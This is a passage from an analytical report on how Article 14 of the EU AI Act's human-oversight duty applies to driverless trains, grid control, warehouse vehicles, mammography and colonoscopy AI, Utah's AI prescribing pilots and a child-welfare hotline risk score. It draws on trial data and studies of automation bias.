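Driverless lines have their own failures. In February 2024 a train in Toulouse missed a station and a passenger pulled an evacuation handle. More than 1,000 people then had to leave eight trains between stations. A fault in the guidance system of one of the two lines in Rennes hurt nobody, but the regulator kept the line closed for over five months in 2024. Such failures disrupt service but are mostly safe, because the trains stop.

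In January 2022, a passenger in Shanghai died after a platform door trapped her and a driverless train struck her. The OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022), an entry in an incident database, attributes the death to a malfunction or an operational error, which leaves open whether a machine or a person was at fault. Platform doors keep people away from trains, but someone caught in them needs another safeguard, such as a sensor that prevents the train from leaving.

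Community of Metros' *Research* found that some cities keep staff on trains that could run without them. An attendant has time to calm passengers or lead an evacuation, but the metros have assigned collision prevention to equipment that can react faster than a person.

### Power grids and decisions in milliseconds

Supply and demand in an electricity grid have to match at every moment. If a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to drop at once, and other equipment has to make up the shortfall within seconds. European grids run at 50 cycles per second, so ten cycles pass in the roughly 200 milliseconds that a person waiting for a light to come on needs to press a button. No overseer can approve or veto individual actions at that speed.

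Electricity grids used automatic protection long before AI. Conventional protective relays disconnect a faulty line without human approval, under conditions that engineers set in advance. Setting such conditions is harder for AI because engineers can't fully predict what a trained model will do. AI safety components in electricity supply are on the Act's Annex III list, so Article 14 will apply to them.

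In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose dividing oversight of AI in critical infrastructure by task. The AI would act alone, within fixed safety limits, when it has to balance the grid within milliseconds or stop one failure from setting off others. In steady operation, a person would supervise and could take over. To restore supply after a failure, the AI would need human approval for each major step, and in a crisis people would set its goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen drew these categories from earlier research and did not test them on a grid.

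For example, an AI system might control a large battery that steadies the grid's frequency. Engineers could let the AI change the battery's output by at most 50 megawatts, and fit a conventional relay that disconnects the battery if the voltage leaves a safe range. The AI could not change either limit. An operator would watch its behaviour over several minutes and could press a stop button to switch to a simple fixed rule, under which the battery supplies more power the further the frequency falls. The safe state here is this simpler controller, because turning the battery off could be dangerous if the grid needed it at that moment.

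This arrangement seems to fit Article 14 reasonably well. The operator can intervene and bring the system to a safe state, as paragraph 4(e) requires. They can't override each output under paragraph 4(d), but the five abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and an override that always came too late would protect nobody. If people only set the limits beforehand and read the logs afterwards, the provider would have a weaker case for compliance. How far independent safeguards like the relay can reduce the oversight duty is a separate legal question.

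Sharma and Pursiainen want people to approve actions whose errors could cause major harm. The nuclear rule suggests giving more weight to how much time there is to act. Some of the most consequential actions in a power station are automatic because they can't wait, and operators do worst in the first minutes of an emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen partly accept both points, since they leave the fastest grid actions to machines and note that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis. Restoring power after a large blackout can take hours, so there is usually time for a person to check each step. But that person needs measurements that don't come through the AI system. If the AI misreads which lines are live, an operator who sees only its version of the grid will probably approve its mistake.

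## A warehouse vehicle: can independent safeguards reduce the oversight duty?

Suppose a company makes a driverless vehicle that carries pallets around a busy warehouse. An AI system plans its route, steers it, and slows it down when the cameras detect a person. The vehicle has safeguards that work without the AI. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front and, if anything comes too close, cuts the power and applies the brakes. A separate limiter caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and fences keep the vehicle out of certain areas.

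A worker steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and the AI fails to detect them. If the scanner takes 0.3 seconds to respond and the brakes then slow the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second squared, it stops after 1.2 metres. Someone watching on a screen who needed two seconds to react would press the stop button after the vehicle had hit the worker. At twice the speed, the vehicle would need 3.9 metres to stop even with the scanner, so the speed limiter matters as much as the scanner.

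A manufacturer with this design might reasonably ask what a human overseer would add, and whether the law requires one.

### Which law covers the vehicle

An AI system inside a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe two ways to be a safety component, one of which is to have the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. The Commission's example is a vision system that detects people near an industrial robot and stops or slows it, which is very close to what this vehicle's cameras do. An AI system that supervised the scanner would also be a safety component, so a manufacturer who adds AI as a safeguard also adds a regulated component.

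The other way depends on what happens when the AI fails, whatever its purpose. The Commission mentions software that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a malfunction could injure someone. Route-planning software could qualify the same way, since a bad route might send a vehicle into a rack.

The safeguards could affect whether Article 14 applies at all. The Commission wants failures judged in the context of the whole product and says that a theoretical danger isn't enough. A manufacturer could argue that the scanner, limiter and fences make any failure of the route planner harmless, so the planner isn't a safety component. That would be hard to show, because damage to property counts as harm and a scanner that monitors the floor may not detect an overhanging load.

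Whether the vehicle needs a third-party assessment depends on which part protects people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists the products that face stricter assessment. The list includes machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes devices that detect people, but not autonomous vehicles as such. If the AI only steered and a conventional scanner provided all the protection, the vehicle would seem to fall outside the list, and its AI outside the high-risk class. Using the AI's cameras to protect people can bring the vehicle onto the list and its AI into the high-risk class.

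The phrase "self-evolving" is unclear. A model that keeps learning in the warehouse fits it, but one the manufacturer trained once and then froze may not. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four trade associations, including the one for materials handling equipment, complained that the meaning was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. European trade unions objected. The associations dropped the request in March 2026 without giving a reason.

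As with cars and civil aircraft, Article 14 won't apply to the vehicle directly, even if its AI is high-risk. Instead, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26 isn't among them, so the AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers with authority would not apply to the company running the warehouse. Any such duty would have to come from national workplace safety law.

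*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, describes the change as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The interpretation of Article 14 therefore still matters for the vehicle. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may also use those written for the AI Act.

### What the machinery rules already ask for

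The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about 18 months before the new AI requirements are due. It already has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines that perform all their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a person gives it orders remotely.

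"Where relevant", the machine must also have a *supervisory function*, which the European Union defines as "remote non permanent surveillance". A supervisor receives information and alerts and can only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position. To give these orders, the supervisor must be able to see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices must be working. This rule sensibly prevents a supervisor from ordering a vehicle with a broken scanner to drive on. Read literally, it would also block a remote order to stop that vehicle, which can't be what the legislators wanted. Another provision requires that nothing impede stopping.

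The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Because the surveillance is "non permanent", this rule most naturally means that the connection must be live, but the supervisor may do other work until an alert arrives. The regulation sets no response time and no limit on how many vehicles one person supervises. It does direct designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a job watching a screen for eight hours would be hard to justify.

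### The argument for less oversight

The manufacturer's argument for a lighter duty under Article 14, or under machinery rules that reflect it, has four premises:

1. Article 9(5) puts safe design and protective measures ahead of information and training.
2. Article 14(2) directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the other requirements have done their work.
3. Article 14(3) requires oversight to be commensurate with the risk, and Article 14(4) requires its five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".
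4. In this vehicle, the safeguards leave little risk.

It follows that the vehicle needs less oversight than the same vehicle without the safeguards.

The first premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. Under Article 9(5), providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must then judge the residual risk acceptable. None of these requirements establishes that a protective measure can replace an overseer. Article 8(1) fills part of this gap by requiring providers to take their risk management into account when they meet the other requirements, including Article 14.

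The EU's machinery rules are more explicit. Under them, emergency stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Machines are also exempt from needing an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. These provisions don't govern how a mobile machine drives, but they show that EU legislators have been willing to waive a human control that would not reduce risk.

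In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets Article 9(5)'s limit on the remaining risk using a principle from safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, providers would have to keep reducing a risk until further reductions were grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

Suppose a watcher who earns €50,000 a year monitors 20 vehicles and prevents half of the serious injuries they would otherwise cause. If each vehicle would otherwise seriously injure someone once in ten years, the watcher would prevent one injury a year. If the safeguards cut that rate to once in a thousand years, the watcher would prevent one injury a century, at a cost of €5 million. On Teichmann's reading, the manufacturer could argue that this cost is disproportionate and spend the money on a better scanner. But the test in Article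 9(5) is what is technically feasible in design, and it doesn't mention cost, so a court might be less receptive to the argument than a safety engineer would be.

The fourth premise is factual, and it is false if the safeguards aren't independent. Scanners often protect a smaller area while a vehicle is docking, because the vehicle has to get close to a shelf. If the AI decides when to switch to the smaller area, an AI error can leave a worker unprotected. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to prevent a machine from changing its own settings where this could create a hazard. The scanner and a remote stop button may also rely on the same brakes, and then neither helps if the brakes fail.

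### The case against

Article 14(1) has no exception, although the legislators wrote one into paragraph 5, on biometric matches. The language about proportion appears only in the later paragraphs, which describe how to arrange the oversight. The July 2026 amendments also allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for products such as medical devices. It would be odd to create this procedure if each manufacturer could already waive the requirement by fitting a good scanner. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, likewise calls human oversight "a prerequisite for compliance".

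Safeguards also cover only the hazards that somebody foresaw. If the vehicle started parking in front of a fire exit, the scanner wouldn't react, because nobody would be in danger of being hit. Similarly, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone. Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers are meant to detect "unexpected performance", which a scanner with one fixed rule can't do for them. This doesn't require constant watching. A person who reviews the day's routes each evening may be more likely to notice the blocked fire exit than one who glances at 20 moving dots.

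A scanner also can't assess effects on fundamental rights, which Article 14(2) covers too. The vehicle's cameras record workers all day, and an employer might use the footage to rate how fast they work. That use would probably make the system high-risk on a second ground, under the employment heading of Annex III, and Article 14 would then apply to it directly. The scanner does protect people more equally than the AI in one respect. It measures distance, so it can stop for a person in a wheelchair without first recognising them as a person.

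Recital 73 calls for both built-in constraints and responsiveness to the operator. The limiter and scanner provide the constraints, but a vehicle that did not respond to its operator would still fall short. The recital also helps the manufacturer a little, because it treats constraints as part of oversight.

Even the proportionality language in Article 14(3) partly supports stricter oversight, because it mentions the system's autonomy as well as its risks. A vehicle that drives itself all day is highly autonomous, so the manufacturer has to show that the low risk outweighs that autonomy.

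### No overseer, lighter oversight, or the same oversight

These arguments could lead to three conclusions. Article 14(1) rules out the strongest, that the vehicle needs no overseer, as long as the system is high-risk. A manufacturer who wants to avoid the oversight requirement has a better chance by showing that the AI isn't a safety component or that the vehicle doesn't need a third-party assessment.

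At the other extreme, the manufacturer would have to provide the same oversight as without the scanner, but would rely on it less. The risk assessment would assume that the overseer prevents no collisions, much as the designers of a nuclear plant assume that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes. This is good engineering practice, but as a reading of the law it gives the word "commensurate" no effect. Oversight is not commensurate with risk if a vehicle can become a hundred times safer without any change in the oversight required.

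The Act's text best supports lighter oversight, in which someone must be able to find out what the vehicle is doing and stop it, but nobody has to watch it continuously. Periodic review alone would probably be too little, because Article 14(1) covers the time when the system is in use and Article 14(4)(e) lists the ability to stop it. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on systems where real-time intervention is infeasible, but the warehouse vehicle doesn't need that clause, because a remote stop is easy to fit. The stop would help in slow emergencies, though it would come too late for the worker behind the rack.

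No court has ruled on any of this, because the duty isn't yet in force. Judges may have to decide whether oversight can be "effective" if the overseer can't prevent the fastest accidents. They may also have to decide whether a provider can count safeguards that the customer installs, such as fences, and how much residual risk is acceptable. For machinery, the Commission could answer some of these questions first when it writes the new requirements.

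### What the vehicle's overseer would do

Lighter oversight changes the overseer's job, as some likely problems show:

| Problem | Independent safeguard | The overseer's task |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fails to slow down for a worker | Scanner and speed limiter | Test both regularly and investigate each scanner stop |
| The vehicle heads for an area closed to it | Fence | Check that nobody has moved the fence or propped a gate open |
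| A load shifts and starts to lean | None | Stop the vehicle remotely |
| The vehicle parks in front of a fire exit | None | Move it to a safe position and have the route changed |
| A manager uses the footage to rate workers | None | Report it to someone who can stop it |

For the first two problems, the overseer mostly checks the safeguards instead of watching the AI. This suits people better, because a weekly test has a clear result and doesn't require hours of attention. The Machinery Regulation already requires that users be able to test safety functions where applicable.

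Investigating the scanner's stops also shows whether the AI is getting worse. If the stops rise from the usual five a week to 40, the AI may have stopped recognising people in new uniforms, even though nobody has been hurt. Without that check, a good safeguard could hide a failing AI until the scanner also failed. The European Union requires self-evolving machines to record data on their software's safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only to demonstrate conformity to the authorities. The manufacturer may therefore need to provide a separate log for the overseer.

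The lighter oversight is justified only while the safeguards stay in place. If the warehouse removes a fence to save space or raises the speed limit to move more pallets, the fourth premise fails.

### Why a CV-screening tool is different

A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its use, so Article 14 applies to it directly. The first three premises of the manufacturer's argument also hold here. The provider should design risks out first, for example by keeping photographs and dates of birth away from the program. But the fourth premise fails, because no device can protect a rejected applicant the way the scanner protects the worker.

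A scanner can measure how close someone is to the vehicle, and everyone agrees that a collision is bad. But no sensor can detect that the program has rejected a good nurse, and the hospital may never find out, because it won't see her work. There is also no agreed limit on how many such errors are tolerable. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias and leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time.

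The closest equivalent to the scanner is an automatic monitor that compares how often the program shortlists different groups. Suppose the program shortlists 20% of men and 15% of equally qualified women. A gap of that size would become statistically significant at the usual 95% level only after about 440 applicants of each sex. By then, about 22 women would have missed a place they would have got at the men's rate, and the monitor couldn't identify them. It also wouldn't detect an error affecting one applicant, such as a misread foreign degree. The provider should still fit such a monitor, since it may reveal a pattern that no individual recruiter would see.

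The hospital could also prevent the program from rejecting anyone, which would work rather like a fence. But people would then have to read the lowest-ranked applications, so this safeguard consists largely of human review.

An overseer can also do far more here than in the warehouse, because recruiters usually have days to decide and can do the job without the program. Article 14 therefore supports fuller oversight of the CV tool than of the vehicle, with people who can review individual cases, including rejections, and change the result before the hospital writes to the applicants.

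## Breast screening: radiologists working with AI

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists separately read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes this as repetitive work on hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Programmes are also short of radiologists.

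AI can read mammograms too. Radiologists have time to look at each case and can read mammograms without AI, so a clinic can choose how much human reading to keep and for which women.

### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

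Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main results in The Lancet. The table adds the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review:

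| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

About 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm in each group. The AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the researchers' goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%.

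Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that two radiologists read only about 12% of the examinations in the AI group. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the trial kept the second reading only where the AI rated the risk as high.

The Norwegian data help to explain why so much less reading did no detectable harm. The same version of the software gave 87% of the cancers that screening found a score of 10. If the Swedish images were similar, about one in 20 examinations with a score of 10 contained such a cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. The first reader would catch most of the few cancers in the low-scoring images, so a second reader would have had almost nothing left to find but could still have raised false alarms. By the break-even formula, the error rate on these images was probably too low to justify a second check.

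The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The 80.5% figure includes all of them as successes. The AI group did have fewer invasive cancers between screenings (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). This is encouraging, but the researchers present these figures only as descriptive.

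The trial changed both the number of readers and the help they got, so it can't show which raised detection. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that. According to the 2026 review, an AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference within the range the researchers had set as acceptable. Radiologists still had a role when the AI read alone, though. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss doubtful cases.

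### When the AI is wrong

In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when radiologists get bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. The suggestions were right for the first ten, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The radiologists graded this share correctly:

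| Experience | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that the researchers did not test anyone without AI. Some of the errors might therefore have happened without it.

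Another team, Taib, Partridge and colleagues, filled that gap in a 2026 follow-up, *Automation bias in action*. Ten experienced readers from the UK's screening programme read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

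False alarms from the AI did less damage. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% unaided. One explanation is that readers can examine a marked area and reject it, but have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is probably too small to fully explain the fall in detection.

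A Milan study, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, found that readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases. But readers were more accurate with AI than without it in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study using mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer.

### When the AI is right

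Radiologists can also give too little weight to good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023), 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information, and others with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

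The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved closer to the AI's. They did better when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

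One of the two mistakes Agarwal and colleagues identify is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fits the data, the AI's evidence has a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own evidence 0.88, where 1 is full weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not, and the AI supplies evidence that should raise the odds to 16 to 1. With a weight of 0.26, the odds rise only to about 2 to 1.

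The radiologists' other mistake was treating the AI's assessment as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. A radiologist who has already taken a faint shadow into account may count it again when the AI detects it. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them on average.

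Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Radiologists would take part in about half of cases if missing a disease were harmful enough. This fits the Vaccaro meta-analysis, which found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Agarwal's finding may not fully apply to current practice, because the AI was an academic model published in 2019 and the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of its work.

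Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These radiologists mostly relied on the AI too little, and a warning about automation bias might have made that worse.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

A doctor who gets used to AI may become worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. AI can highlight them on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

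In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, still lower than before the software arrived.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the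 bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, as would happen if luck had inflated those rates.

Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience also seem unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. If AI did cause the fall, they may have paid less attention when the AI was off.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and had a rate of 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences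 between patients, this final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

The Norwegian result makes a drop as large as the Polish one look unlikely for the experienced doctors, although six doctors is a small group and the two studies counted different growths. Neither study covers doctors who have used AI in every procedure for years, and these are the doctors a hospital would depend on if its AI suddenly failed.

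### Why the results differ

The Swedish trial used AI to decide how many people should read an image. In the experiments, people had to combine their own judgement with the AI's, which Agarwal and colleagues found they do badly. The Swedish design relied less on people combining the two, though its radiologists also got some help from the AI.

Sorting also changes how often a reader sees a cancer, which matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, calculates that if about 0.4% of women screened have cancer, removing half of the exams raises the share among the rest to only 0.8% (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). On the rough figures above, about 5% of the Swedish images with a score of 10 had a cancer, compared with only about one in 1,000 of the other images, which went to a single reader. The human check was probably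 weakest on those other images, though they also had the fewest cancers to find.

It also matters whether radiologists see the images or the AI's result first. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read the images without knowing the AI's result, so its mistakes could not influence their reading. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to form their own view before they open the AI's output. This is an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect them completely. In the chest X-ray experiment, some radiologists always diagnosed each patient without AI first, and the estimates of how badly people weigh the AI's evidence come partly from them.

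In both experiments with bad mammography advice, the AI was wrong far more often than a clinic would normally see, in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and 28 of Taib's 60. Suppose instead that the AI misses the cancer in ten of 100 women who have it. At Taib's rates, radiologists would find seven of those ten cancers without AI and four with it. They would still find more cancers overall with AI if it helped them find more than three extra among the other 90 women. So bad advice can be very harmful in single cases even when AI increases the total number of cancers found.

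Training is the least certain of the remedies. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that AI systems should show how probable each output is, and that users should learn how the system reaches its outputs and feel accountable for their own decisions. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities and misused them. Experience also did not reliably predict which of them benefited from AI.

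The record of older software also gives buyers reason to be cautious. Pesapane recalls that US clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A clinic could also let the AI's track record determine how much its doctors review. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

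- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), says that the state does not endorse the technology.

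Utah had already used staged review for an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

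Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in its first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review.

It is sensible to start with full review and loosen it later, because nobody knows a new system's error rate in advance. But 100 patients is a short track record. If the physicians found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error.

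A weekly sample is also slow to reveal a decline in the AI's accuracy. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and the AI began to get 2% wrong, they would have only a one in three chance of seeing an error in any week. That delay may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm, but it would be much harder to defend for cancer screening.

A track record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. In the Norwegian data, an update improved the system, raising the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%. Another update might not be an improvement, so the system should return to an earlier stage of review after a major update.

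### What Article 14 would ask

Medical AI usually becomes high-risk through product law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions falls into class IIa or higher and so needs a third-party assessment. Mammography AI is therefore high-risk. Article 14 is due to apply to it from August 2028, unless the Commission uses its power to limit how the article applies to medical devices. The clinic would be the deployer, and its radiologists would be the overseers.

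Article 14 doesn't prescribe a number of readers. Its demands would probably differ between four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can correct the AI | What Article 14 would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides whether one or two radiologists read | At least one radiologist for every woman | The single reader can request a second reader, and the clinic tracks missed cancers by score |
| AI replaces one of two readers | One radiologist, plus a consensus conference | The radiologist reads before seeing the AI's result |
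| AI marks images for a single radiologist | That radiologist | Strong measures against automation bias, such as hiding the marks until the radiologist has recorded a view |
| AI clears low-risk images with no human reader | Nobody, for most cleared images | Regular sample checks, a way to stop the system, and strong evidence that this is safe |

The last arrangement is the hardest to justify, because a missed cancer can be fatal and a clinic has days to look at a mammogram, unlike a grid operator, who has milliseconds to act. In its favour, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, and a reader who sees one cancer in 1,000 images may add little. The Swedish trial can't settle the question, because a radiologist read every image.

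Monitoring is also slow in all four arrangements, because a cancer that the AI missed may not come to light for two years. A clinic that waits for such cases would learn about a fault too late. It could instead watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden change in the share of women with a score of 10, and have radiologists reread a random sample of low-scoring images without seeing the scores.

For breast screening, the safe state in Article 14(4)(e) means going back to two human readers. A clinic that had used AI to cut its readings by 44% would then have to do 79% more readings than it had been doing. If it had cut its staff to match, women would wait longer for their results, and some cancers would grow in the meantime. The provider's instructions should therefore tell clinics to keep enough trained readers available, or to arrange for another clinic to help.

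## Judges, caseworkers and recruiters: human review of scores about people

Radiologists eventually learn about some of the cancers they missed, but recruiters rarely find out that they rejected a good nurse, and a judge can't know whether someone who stayed in jail would have come back to court. This makes it hard for reviewers to learn from their mistakes and for researchers to count them. A few studies get around this problem, with very different results.

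### A hotline with faulty scores

When someone calls the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records to predict whether the county will remove a child from the home and whether someone will report the child again. If the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the tool flags the call, and the worker can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

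A fault sometimes fed the tool wrong data, such as a zero where the records showed earlier contact with the county. Most of the resulting scores were close to what they should have been, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses data on 11,802 calls to compare the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have produced.

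The workers noticed many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since after investigating, the county provided services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated calls that should have been flagged about as often as calls that were flagged.

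Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 43% of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged calls. If every correct flag deserved an investigation, then by the break-even formula this part of the review reduced errors only if more than about 40% of the flags were wrong. That test would be too harsh, because a high score alone isn't enough reason to visit a family. For example, the county may have investigated the same family a week earlier.

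De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers caught so many errors. They had heard the call and could still open the original records, so they had information that the fault hadn't affected. They had also learned to do the job without a score, which won't be true of people who join later. The tool showed them only a number, not the facts behind it. If they had seen those facts, they might have noticed the fault, or they might have decided they didn't need to open the records.

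The study shows only that workers can catch a malfunction, because it counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool would have produced without the fault. Even a tool that works as designed will misjudge some families, and those errors may be much harder to spot because the records behind them can also mislead the worker.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

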